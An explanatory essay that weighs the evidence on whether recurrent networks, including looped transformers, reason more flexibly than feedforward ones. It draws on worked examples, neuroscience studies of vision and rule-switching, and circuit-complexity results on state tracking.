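# Does recurrence help neural networks reason flexibly? How to judge the evidence for recurrent and feedforward designs

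## Recurrent and feedforward networks, and what counts as flexible reasoning

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the constants in those operations until the outputs are close to the desired ones. In a feedforward network, information passes from input to output once, through a fixed series of stages. In a recurrent network, some stages run repeatedly, each time on the result of the previous run. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) remark in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* that machine learning has rediscovered recurrence in every decade. It returned to general discussion in September 2026, when Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, discussed rumours about the architecture of OpenAI's newest model. Whether recurrence makes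 a network better at reasoning is still an open question.

### Layers, weights and the transformer

Each stage of a network is a layer. A layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a table of constants called weights, and puts every entry of the result through a fixed non-linear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought = Recurrent*, write this as

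h⁽ⁱ⁾ = σ(W⁽ⁱ⁾ h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾)

where h⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of layer i, W⁽ⁱ⁾ its weights and σ the non-linear function. The index on W matters: every layer has weights of its own and uses them once. A feedforward network is a stack of such layers. There is also a test by wiring, which *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) gives. Draw the connections as arrows. If no path leads back to its own starting point, the network is feedforward and computes a static mapping from inputs to outputs. A single closed path makes it recurrent, with an internal state that changes step by step.

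The transformer, the design behind current language models, is a feedforward network for sequences. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a small feedforward network then processes each vector separately. As Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, information in a transformer travels only from shallow layers to deep ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. Even when the model works through a long text, nothing that a deep layer has computed returns to a shallow layer.

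### Recurrence over time, over depth and through text

A recurrent network applies one function to its own result:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x)

Here h(t) is the state after t steps, x is the input, and f is a layer or group of layers that uses the same weights at every step.

In recurrence over time, the network receives a new item of the input at each step, so x becomes x(t). A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, for example, takes a sentence word by word, and its state has to hold whatever information it will need to process later words.

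A network with recurrence over depth runs the same layers on the whole input several times before it gives an output. A transformer built this way is called a looped transformer or a recurrent-depth transformer, and the survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) uses the two names interchangeably. This kind of computation is called latent reasoning because the intermediate results stay as vectors and are never turned into words.

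A language model can be recurrent through the text it writes, even without a loop in its network. It produces one token, appends it to the input and runs again on the longer text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) states this rule formally. When the tokens spell out intermediate reasoning, researchers call them a chain of thought. Each run is feedforward, but the token produced from the last layer's output becomes part of the first layer's input on the next run.

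That channel is narrow because a token carries only part of the state behind it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the loss with the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. A model that keeps the last two numbers can compute the next with one addition. If it keeps only whether the latest number exceeds 1,000, it has to start again. So a chain of thought can stand in for recurrence only where the text records what the next step needs. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that a chain of thought also lengthens the text the model must process, whereas repeating layers does not. Le and colleagues do not count chain of thought as recurrent depth. Still, anyone comparing a looped model with a "feedforward" language model should check whether the feedforward one may write before it answers, because if so, the comparison is between two kinds of recurrence.

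### Unrolling the loop

Run a recurrent network for three steps from a starting state h(0):

h(1) = f(h(0), x)

h(2) = f(h(1), x)

h(3) = f(h(2), x)

A feedforward network with three layers computes exactly the same h(1), h(2) and h(3) if each layer has a copy of the weights in f and a connection from x. The same construction works for any finite number of steps T and gives T layers with identical weights (or T groups of layers, if f contains several). *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, introduces recurrent networks as feedforward networks that share parameters across time steps.

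It follows that whatever a recurrent network computes in finitely many steps, some feedforward network can compute too. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) therefore calls the necessity of recurrence a myth. In *Going in circles is the way forward*, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) accept the equivalence but draw the opposite conclusion, because an unrolled network may be too deep for any brain or computer to hold, and because feedforward networks are just the special case of recurrent networks that have no cycles. Both sides have the mathematics right. The remaining dispute is about resources and learning, where the two designs do differ.

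One difference between recurrent and feedforward networks is that recurrent networks reuse the same weights at every step. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) compares a block of four layers run eight times with a stack of 32 separate layers. Both have an effective depth of 32, since each input passes through 32 layer applications, but the looped model stores 3.22 million parameters and the stack 25.72 million. Sharing weights also restricts the network, because every step must use the same function. How much this restriction hurts performance depends on what a comparison holds equal. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte add that a deep network can be converted into a loop only if the problem contains some operation worth repeating.

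The loop also has a persistent state. Because f takes its own output as input, that output has to stay in a form that f can use again, whereas a stack of separate layers can change the form from one layer to the next. In recurrence over time, the state also carries over from one input item to the next.

Finally, a recurrent network can run its loop five times or fifty with the same weights, whereas unrolling fixes the number of steps, T, when the engineer builds the network. The extra steps won't necessarily improve the answer.

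### How a looped transformer is usually laid out

Looped language models often repeat only their middle. Huginn, the 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues trained, has two opening layers (the prelude), a core block of four layers, and two closing layers (the coda):

e = P(x)

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), for i = 1, …, r

p = C(s(r))

The prelude P runs once and converts the tokens into vectors e. The core R runs r times on a state s that starts as random numbers. The coda C runs once and converts the final state into probabilities for the next token.

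The processed input e enters the core at every repetition, a practice called input injection. Geiping and colleagues justify it by analogy with gradient descent, which seeks a function's lowest point through many small downhill moves. Each move depends on both the current position and the data that define the function. If the data came in only at the start, the end point would depend on where the process began. Some looped models supply the input only at the first step, as *Solve the Loop* (2026) notes, and injection does not always help. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) tried several forms of it on a looped decision model. On the newly added base models, the only changes distinguishable from statistical noise were drops of about 1.5 points.

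Effective depth is the number of opening layers, plus core layers times repetitions, plus closing layers. Huginn stores eight layers and, at 32 repetitions, executes 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. A test model in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) stores 28 layers and executes 8 + 12 × 8 + 8 = 112. Other designs have no separate opening or closing layers. Ouro, another looped language model, runs its entire stack of 48 layers four times, according to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026). Calling a model "looped" therefore tells readers little about how much of it repeats or how often.

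### Five arrows through a table of eight

The designs are easy to compare on a small problem called pointer chasing. Each entry in a table has an arrow to another entry, and the task is to start somewhere and follow a given number of arrows. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes this as looking up q(1), then q(q(1)), and so on. Of the rows below, the problem supplies only the one for one arrow. A solver can compute the other two from it.

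| Start at | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one arrow | 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| After two arrows | 6 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| After four arrows | 5 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

Start at 1 and follow five arrows.

A recurrent network needs only one rule, which is to replace the current entry with the one it points to. The state goes through 1, 4, 6, 8, 5, 2, so the answer is 2. The table is the input x, and the network needs access to it at every step, which makes this a simple example of input injection. To follow seven arrows, the network applies the same rule two more times.

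Five separate layers can go through the same entries, but each layer has its own copy of the lookup rule, so training has to teach the rule five times. If no training problem had more than three arrows, nothing in training would have taught the fourth and fifth layers to do a lookup. The network would also have no layer to handle a sixth arrow.

The doubling shortcut works on the whole table instead of one entry. Composing the one-arrow row with itself gives the two-arrow row. For example, 1 points to 4 and 4 points to 6, so two arrows from 1 lead to 6. The solver computes all eight entries this way at the same time. Composing the two-arrow row with itself then gives the four-arrow row. Since five is four plus one, the solver follows one arrow from 1 to 4 while it builds the two-arrow row, then builds the four-arrow row, then looks up 4 in it and gets 2. This takes three sequential stages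 instead of the direct method's five, but uses 18 lookups instead of five. For a thousand arrows, the shortcut takes ten stages and the direct method takes a thousand.

Attention suits this kind of parallel work. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved for a closely related task that the depth an efficient transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hops. So a long chain of arrows does not by itself rule out a feedforward network, although a fixed depth does set formal limits on other tasks. A loop can also do the doubling, since it only has to repeat one operation, composing the table with itself. This particular table has a second shortcut. Its eight entries form a single ring, so following three arrows backward from 1 also leads to 2.

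Sesodia and colleagues ran the experiment on rings of 16 entries with up to 15 arrows. Their four-layer block, run eight times, learned the task in all five training runs. The 32 separate layers failed in all five at the same learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) but succeeded in four of five at a lower one. The separate layers could evidently do the task, but training found the solution less readily. Each repetition of the block does not necessarily follow one arrow. On a similar task, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, saw some repetitions advance one entry, some advance two, and some stay in place after reaching the target.

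### Four abilities to test

"Flexible reasoning" is too loose a phrase to measure. It covers at least four abilities, and a network can have one without the others.

**Extrapolation** means solving harder instances than those in training, such as chains of twenty arrows after training on chains of up to five. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) distinguishes the number of steps a problem requires from the number of times the network loops. A model may solve longer problems with its usual number of loops, or only with more. Le and colleagues warn that a score that rises with extra loops doesn't show that the model can handle unfamiliar depths if training already included the depths tested.

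**Recombining known facts or skills.** A network that has learned who directed a film and where that director was born can be asked a multi-hop question, such as where the film's director was born. A proper test includes every individual fact in training but holds back some of the combinations. The looped transformer in *DiscoLoop* (2026) fitted all its training facts and two-step chains perfectly but still made some errors on the held-back chains. It made them even though it identified the linking entity with near certainty and its loop had learned the second fact.

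**Switching between rules by context.** Here the table stays the same and only the instruction changes: forward or backward, one arrow or two. The network must change its procedure without retraining. Although the same layers run every time, one set of weights can hold more than one rule, with the state determining which applies. Wu and colleagues froze a trained loop and learned a small linear adjustment to the state entering it. With the adjustment, one more run of the loop gave the next entry in 99.6% of cases, against 48.2% without it. A different adjustment gave the entry two arrows on in 98.2% of cases. However, the researchers supplied the adjustments, whereas a network given a written cue would have to set the state itself.

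**Spending more computation on harder inputs.** van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a recurrent image classifier that stops once its confidence passes a threshold, so it takes fewer steps on easy pictures than on hard ones. It was about as accurate as feedforward networks of matching size that used the same average amount of computation, but a single recurrent network could operate at many different levels of computation. In Huginn, Geiping and colleagues found that scores on simple science questions levelled off after fewer repetitions than scores on school mathematics problems. A test of this ability has to count the computation the model actually performs. Le and colleagues cite an examination of Ouro's released code, which found that the model runs all its repetitions even when the stopping rule selects an early answer.

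## Why recurrence is thought to support flexible thinking: brains and trained recurrent networks

The brain is the most flexible reasoner anyone has studied, and its wiring is full of loops. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, every feedforward connection in the visual system has one or more connections of other kinds parallel to it. Some are lateral connections between neurons in the same area, and others are feedback connections from a later area to an earlier one. Many researchers take this as a reason to build loops into artificial networks. Mozer and colleagues extend the argument from vision to thinking in general. They treat the mind as a state that changes with each new input, and a recurrent network updates its state in the same way.

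The wiring alone doesn't show what the loops are for. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte argue that recurrence is a fundamentally better algorithm for vision. They also consider a weaker view, that a feedforward pass does the main visual processing and feedback only adjusts it, for instance by directing attention. To support the stronger view, experiments have to show that behaviour depends on the loops and that a network without loops would do worse.

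### Object recognition in monkeys

Object recognition is a demanding test because people and monkeys identify an object within about 200 milliseconds, which seems to leave little time for loops. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) looked for images that primates recognise easily but AlexNet, an early feedforward image classifier with eight layers, does not. They showed 1,320 images of ten kinds of object to 88 people and two monkeys. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose between two objects. Primates did far better than AlexNet on 266 "challenge" images and about equally well on 149 "control" images.

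The researchers then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. For every 10-millisecond interval, they trained a simple classifier to identify the object from the activity at those sites. The median time at which the classifier became as accurate as the monkeys was 115 milliseconds after the picture appeared for control images and 145 for challenge images. Neurons began responding to both sets at the same moment, so slow transmission from the eye does not explain the delay. About 24 milliseconds of delay remained after the researchers equalised contrast and other low-level properties, so differences in those properties do not explain it either. Signals need roughly 10 to 15 milliseconds to pass from one stage of the pathway to the next, so a 30-millisecond delay leaves time for about two more stages of processing.

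AlexNet's activity matched the early part of the brain's response much better than the late part. One of its top layers accounted for 44% of the explainable variation between 90 and 110 milliseconds, and for less than 20% later. Kar and colleagues also replaced the picture with a scrambled one after a short interval, a technique that earlier work had linked to disrupting feedback. This hurt recognition of the challenge images more than of the control images when the picture had been visible only briefly. The difference disappeared when the picture was visible for 267 milliseconds.

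These results are good evidence that some pictures need more processing, but weaker evidence that the extra processing has to be recurrent. Kar and colleagues found that feedforward networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late response better than the eight-layer networks did, by 5.8 percentage points, and failed on fewer pictures. A small recurrent network called CORnet also did better than the eight-layer ones. The researchers attribute the deeper networks' improvement to their partly approximating an unrolled loop. If so, AlexNet's main shortcoming was too few sequential steps, and extra layers can supply some of those. The deeper networks were still only a partial match, and the pictures they failed on took the monkeys' brains even longer to resolve. But the researchers did not switch off any feedback connections in this experiment, and they call for experiments that do.

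### Recordings from people, and the trouble with controls

In *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019) used sensors outside the head to record the brain's magnetic fields while 15 people looked at 92 pictures. For each pair of pictures, they measured how much the two patterns of brain activity differed at each moment. The difference between animate and inanimate things peaked at about 160 milliseconds in the highest visual areas and at about 260 in the intermediate areas. In a purely feedforward system, one would expect the intermediate areas to peak first. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (Xie, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also reports that recurrence affects how the human visual system represents pictures.

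Kietzmann and colleagues then trained artificial networks to reproduce the changing patterns, using 141,000 other pictures. A standard feedforward network gives one fixed response per layer and so has no time course. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers let each unit in the feedforward networks build up its own activity gradually. For the average difference between patterns, these networks correlated with the brain data at 0.83, 0.59 and 0.47 in the early, intermediate and high areas, compared with 0.95, 0.93 and 0.97 for the recurrent networks. The recurrent networks also classified 73.9% of new pictures correctly, compared with about 64% for the feedforward networks.

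The two kinds of network had roughly equal numbers of parameters. The feedforward ones reached that number through larger filters, which means that each unit took in a wider patch of the layer below. That turns out to be a poor use of parameters. Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, compared several ways of enlarging a small feedforward classifier on two large picture collections, ImageNet and ecoset:

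| Network | Parameters | Correct on ImageNet | Correct on ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small feedforward network | 11.0 million | 58.42% | 64.25% |
| With larger filters | 39.8 million | 56.46% | 62.81% |
| With more filters per layer | 40.0 million | 60.34% | 66.54% |
| With more layers | 28.9 million | 62.68% | 68.36% |
| With lateral recurrence | 28.9 million | 64.37% | 69.98% |

Enlarging the filters made the network perform worse than the original small network. On ImageNet, the recurrent network leads the network with larger filters by 7.9 points, but leads the one with more layers by only 1.7. Some of the ten-point gap that Kietzmann and colleagues found may therefore reflect a weak comparison network.

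The recurrent network in the table is the early-stopping classifier mentioned earlier, which only matches the accuracy of feedforward networks that use the same amount of computation on average. Without early stopping, when it ran for the same number of cycles on every picture, it was somewhat less accurate than a feedforward network that used a similar amount of computation. Spoerer and colleagues also unrolled the recurrent network and gave every step its own weights. The unrolled version classified pictures better than the original, but it needed 212.7 million parameters, more than seven times as many.

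But the unrolled network was worse at predicting how long people take. Twenty volunteers sorted 96 pictures as animate or inanimate, and the researchers compared their reaction times with the number of steps each network needed to reach a confident answer. The recurrent network trained on ecoset predicted the human times better than every feedforward network tested. The unrolled network carried out the same sequence of operations, so depth cannot explain its worse predictions. Reusing the same weights seems to make a network more like a person in this respect. That is useful to neuroscientists, but an engineer who only wanted correct answers would choose the unrolled network if there were enough memory to store it.

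### How a recurrent network selects the relevant evidence

Changing the rule while the input stays the same is a closer test of reasoning than naming an object. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues showed two monkeys a cloud of moving coloured dots. A cue indicated whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. During the task, the researchers recorded neural activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for following rules.

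Recordings from one monkey suggest that irrelevant evidence reached the prefrontal cortex instead of being blocked beforehand. Strong but irrelevant motion affected prefrontal activity more than moderate, relevant motion did, yet it hardly affected the choice. In the other monkey, the motion results agreed but the colour results were ambiguous.

To find a possible mechanism, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task. The network received noisy motion and colour signals plus a cue, and had to output +1 or −1 at the end. They specified what the network should do but not how, then analysed the solution it learned.

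The activity of all the units at one moment, called the network's state, is a point in a space with many dimensions. When the dots are absent, the state can rest at any of a row of points, called a line attractor. Its position on the line records the evidence so far, and the two ends correspond to the two choices. A burst of evidence pushes the state off the line, and the recurrent connections then bring it back to a position that depends on the rule.

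In a made-up two-dimensional example, the resting points are (a, 0), where a is the total evidence for one of the choices, and the network starts at (0, 0). Under either rule, a pulse of motion moves the state by (1, 1) and a pulse of colour moves it by (1, −1), so both initially raise the first coordinate by 1. Under the motion rule, the state then returns to the line of resting points along a path that keeps the sum of its coordinates constant. Under the colour rule, the path keeps the first coordinate minus the second constant.

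| Rule | After a motion pulse, the state settles at | After a colour pulse, the state settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Report motion | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Report colour | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

The return path doubles the effect of the relevant pulse and cancels the effect of the irrelevant one. Each pulse moves the state from where the last one left it, so the relevant evidence accumulates.

The general version needs a little linear algebra. Close to a resting point, the displacement x changes approximately as dx/dt = Mx, where the matrix M depends on the network's weights and on the current rule. One direction, r, runs along the line, and because the network can rest anywhere on it, Mr = 0. There is also a vector s for which sᵀM = 0. It follows that sᵀx does not change while the network settles. If s is scaled so that sᵀr = 1, a pulse p ends up moving the state along the line by

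sᵀp

Mante and colleagues call s the selection vector. In the example it is (1, 1) under the motion rule and (1, −1) under the colour rule. The cue changes s without changing the network's weights. It moves the state into a different region, where the same weights have a different effect because the units are non-linear.

This explains how one recurrent network with fixed weights can follow two rules. Whether the monkeys' brains do it this way is less certain. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted simpler models directly to the same recordings. In one model, the recurrent dynamics changed with the rule and the inputs stayed the same. In another, the dynamics stayed the same and the inputs changed slightly. Both fitted about equally well, so the selection could happen inside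 the prefrontal loops, or other areas could do part of it by adjusting what they send. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* describes early blocking of irrelevant evidence as still debated. It adds that a change in the inputs can affect the decision only if it lies in a direction to which the recurrent dynamics respond.

Selecting the relevant evidence does not require a loop in any case. Suppose a network receives the total motion evidence m, the total colour evidence k, and a cue c that is 1 for motion and 0 for colour. Let σ replace negative numbers with zero, and let B be larger than any possible total. One layer of four units is enough:

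y = σ(m − B(1 − c)) − σ(−m − B(1 − c)) + σ(k − Bc) − σ(−k − Bc)

When c is 1, the last two terms are zero and the first two give m. When c is 0, the result is k. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) examined this kind of gating in feedforward networks as well as in a recurrent model and in the recordings of Mante and colleagues. The loop adds the running total. A recurrent network can take in the evidence as it arrives and keep only the sum, whereas a feedforward network must be given the sum or the whole sequence as input.

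### Many tasks with one set of weights

In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) trained single recurrent networks on 20 tasks at once. Yang recalls in the Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* (2019) that the project began with the question of why the brain has several areas and a hunch that many tasks call for specialisation. The trained networks showed some specialisation, as their units formed clusters. Yang and colleagues could also get a network to perform certain tasks by combining the instructions for others. One can imagine, for instance, adding "wait before responding" to "respond in the opposite direction".

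*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) examined what such networks reuse across tasks. A dynamical motif is a pattern in how the state moves, such as a set of resting points, that does the same job in several tasks. Four tasks described in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* show why reuse makes sense. In each, the network receives an angle and must report either that angle or its opposite. The angle stays visible in two of the tasks but vanishes in the other two, where the network must remember it. A single mechanism for holding an angle can serve both memory tasks. In the set of 15 tasks described in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a separate input for each task specifies which one to perform, and the inputs shift the network's resting points as a trial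 proceeds.

Studies of animals offer hints of something similar. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* reports on two monkeys that learned to switch between three related tasks. As its title indicates, the tasks shared patterns of neural activity.

*Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons* (Riveland and Pouget, 2024) replaced the task switches with written instructions. A language model converted each instruction into a vector, which a recurrent network used to select its response to a stimulus. On tasks absent from training, the best models averaged 83% correct from the instruction alone. This comes closer to flexible reasoning than switching between two practised rules. However, the language model had already learned a great deal about how instructions relate to one another, so the result cannot be attributed entirely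 to the recurrent network.

The main weakness of this work as evidence for recurrence is that such studies usually don't train a feedforward network on the same tasks. They show how a recurrent network organises many tasks, but not whether another design would do as well. It might, because *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* reports that feedforward networks trained on many tasks also formed abstract representations, which let them learn from few examples and generalise reliably to new tasks. So at least part of the flexibility may come from training on many tasks, whether or not the network is recurrent. Only a study that trained both designs on the same tasks could separate the two causes.

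### Learning a new task with fixed weights

Another argument for recurrence is that a network can learn by storing experience in its state, without changing its weights. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) developed this idea in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They trained a recurrent network on families of related problems, such as choosing repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown odds. The network received its previous choice and reward as part of its input. After this slow training, the researchers froze the weights and gave the network new problems. It still learned quickly from experience, because its state recorded which choices had been rewarded.

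Transformers can do this too, although for a while it looked like something only a recurrent network could do. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3, a transformer, could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, such a model continues with the French for the fourth. If the answer is a single token, the model produces it in one feedforward pass, without even the recurrence that comes from reading back text it has generated.

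A transformer can learn without changing its weights because it keeps its whole history. Mozer and colleagues point out that it often doesn't select what matters from that history until it needs to produce an answer. A recurrent network's state has a fixed size, so it has to select what to keep as the information arrives. The transformer's memory use grows with every token, but it can go back to a detail that seemed unimportant at the time. Learning without weight changes is therefore not evidence that a system is recurrent or needs to be.

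A model that keeps the whole history doesn't necessarily use it well. Mozer and colleagues give an example in which a user told Google's Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". The model answered "lower" to 60 and "lower" to 41, then "higher" to 70. A version that reasons in writing before answering chose 42, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. Mozer and colleagues attribute such errors to the lack of an internal state that the model updates step by step. The second example does not fit that explanation very well, since the number was in the text and the model failed to use it. No recurrent model played the same game for comparison, and Mozer and colleagues note that other models may have been trained to avoid this mistake.

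### From brains to machines

Loops have advantages for brains that have little to do with reasoning. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that neurons and their connections take up space and need energy to grow and maintain, and that the strength of each connection must come from either a genome of limited capacity or limited experience. A loop lets the same tissue do more processing. Evolution could well have favoured loops for that reason alone, even if a much deeper feedforward brain would have been just as clever.

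Engineers face some of the same pressures, though to different degrees. A phone has little memory and a small battery, while a data centre can store seven times as many weights if the result is worth it. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte also describe an experiment by Liao and Poggio on residual networks, a very deep type of feedforward image classifier. Forcing the layers to share weights, as in an unrolled loop, left accuracy about the same with far fewer parameters, so it saved memory without giving the network a new ability.

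The brain evidence therefore justifies the claim that recurrence is sufficient for several kinds of flexible behaviour and uses resources efficiently. It does not show that recurrence is necessary, and the comparisons with deep feedforward networks and transformers give some reason to doubt that it is. Recurrence may still help a network learn from less data. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte raise this possibility, but they acknowledge that feedforward networks with huge numbers of parameters often generalise surprisingly well.

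The analogy is even looser for looped language models. The networks that switch rules and remember angles have recurrence over time, as the brain does, whereas a looped transformer has recurrence over depth, for example by running its middle layers eight times. Mozer and colleagues argue that recurrence over depth does not let a model keep updating a state indefinitely as new tokens come in. Results about the prefrontal cortex may therefore be relevant to LSTMs, but they are much less relevant to looped transformers.

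## Working out whether a task needs more sequential steps than a feedforward network has

Brains show that recurrence can support flexible behaviour, but not which tasks require it. For some tasks, complexity theory (the study of how much computation problems require) gives a fairly definite answer. The method is to break the task into elementary steps, find the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, and check whether the network can perform that many steps in sequence. Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, draw the steps as a graph, with an arrow from each step to every later step that uses its result. The graph's size is the number of steps, and its depth is the length of its longest path. A wide network can handle a large graph, but it may have too few layers for a deep one.

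It is easy to overestimate the depth a task needs, because the obvious procedure is often not the shallowest, as the doubling shortcut for following arrows shows. Sometimes no chain of steps is needed. Mozer and colleagues recall the "latch" problem of the 1990s, in which a network had to retain one bit from early in a long sequence. The problem was a large part of the motivation for the LSTM, but a transformer can attend directly to the early token. Tracking a light switch through many flips also takes fewer sequential steps than it seems to, because the final position depends only on whether the number of flips is odd, and a network can count all the flips at once.

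### Tracking five objects through a shuffle

State tracking means keeping an exact record of something that changes with each item of a sequence. The standard hard case is a shuffle of five objects. Put A to E in places 1 to 5 and make four swaps:

| Places swapped | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | B | C | D | E |
| 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
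| 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
| 2 and 4 | C | D | E | B | A |
| 1 and 2 | D | C | E | B | A |

Counting does not help, because the order matters. If the first two swaps had come in the opposite order, A would have reached place 3 instead of place 5. Looking back for the last mention of A does not help either, because the instructions name places, not objects.

Grouping the swaps does help. The first two swaps move the object in place 1 to place 5, the one in place 5 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1. The last two move 1 to 2, 2 to 4, and 4 to 1. A solver can work out both rearrangements at the same time and then combine them. For instance, an object that starts in place 1 goes to place 5 under the first rearrangement and stays there under the second. So four swaps take two stages, and 1,024 swaps take ten. Each stage is simple, because five objects have only 120 possible arrangements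 and a fixed table can list the result of combining any two.

The chain's length therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps, but a transformer with a fixed number of layers needs a chain whose length doesn't grow at all.

### Two classes of circuits

Complexity theorists study this kind of question with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that operate on bits. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path. Theorists allow a different circuit for each input length n and ask how the depth has to grow as n increases.

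NC1 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with depth proportional to log n, when each gate takes at most two inputs and the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³. In TC0, the depth stays fixed as n grows, but the circuits can use threshold gates, which take any number of inputs and output 1 if at least k of them are 1. These circuits can count and add long lists of numbers in a few layers. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

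*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers falls within TC0 by translating each layer into a circuit. The proof assumes that every number inside the network has about log n bits, which is enough to record a position in the input. So few bits can take only polynomially many values, so a shallow circuit of reasonable size can store the right output for each. This covers the calculations that involve one or two tokens. Attention also has to add up contributions from all n tokens, and threshold gates can do that in constant depth. If a is the depth of the addition circuit, a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth

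3 + (9 + 2a)d

Nothing in this expression grows with n, so a longer input does not give the transformer any more sequential steps.

The pairwise method shows that the five-object shuffle is in NC1. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that it is also as hard as any problem in that class. If constant-depth threshold circuits could track the shuffle, they could solve every problem in NC1, including the evaluation of long nested logical formulas. The proof needs at least five objects. Rearrangements of four or fewer break down into a few rounds of simple counting, which TC0 can handle.

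*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that some more familiar tasks require solving the same problem. Examples are tracking which of five people holds the odd coin after a series of trades, working out the values of variables after many reassignments, and reconstructing a chess position from moves given only as pairs of squares. Ordinary chess notation, which also names the piece, may make the chess task easier.

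### The unproved assumption

The conclusion that no fixed-depth transformer can track shuffles of every length depends on TC0 and NC1 being different. Most complexity theorists believe they are, but Merrill and colleagues note that nobody had proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time is outside TC0. More recent work has kept the condition. *Olmo Hybrid* (April 2026) states its results on state tracking "assuming" that the two classes differ, and the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (August 2026) says only that the larger classes are believed to be more powerful.

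Several old problems in neighbouring areas were solved soon afterwards. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on 23 November that VP differs from VNP. These classes concern circuits that add and multiply numbers, and the proofs show that such circuits need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent of a table of numbers. This result concerns circuit size, for a much harder problem than the shuffle, and does not settle whether constant depth is enough for the problems in NC1.

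Another OpenAI result from the same month gives a lower bound on the size of networks that check a list for duplicates. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) connects this bound to ordinary Boolean circuits. But a shallow circuit can check for duplicates by comparing all pairs at once, so this result does not separate the classes either.

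Claims about the shuffle therefore still depend on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 are different. A proof that they are equal would remove the main formal argument that state tracking needs growing depth, but it would not show that transformers can do the task, because TC0 is only an upper limit on what they can do.

### Depth that grows with the logarithm of the input

Even if the assumption holds, it only rules out a single fixed-depth network that works for all lengths. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, asked how much depth an input of a given length needs. They studied regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, which include the five-object shuffle with its 120 arrangements. Their looped transformer recognises any such language over n tokens with

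8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9

layer applications, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A stack of separate layers needs only 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5. The looped block has to use some of its layers to work out which tokens to combine at the current stage, whereas an engineer can build that information directly into each separate layer.

By the formula for separate layers, 29 layers are enough for 64 tokens and 77 for 262,144. Many current language models have between 30 and 100 layers. So despite the TC0 limit, a model of practical depth could in principle handle shuffles much longer than anyone is likely to type.

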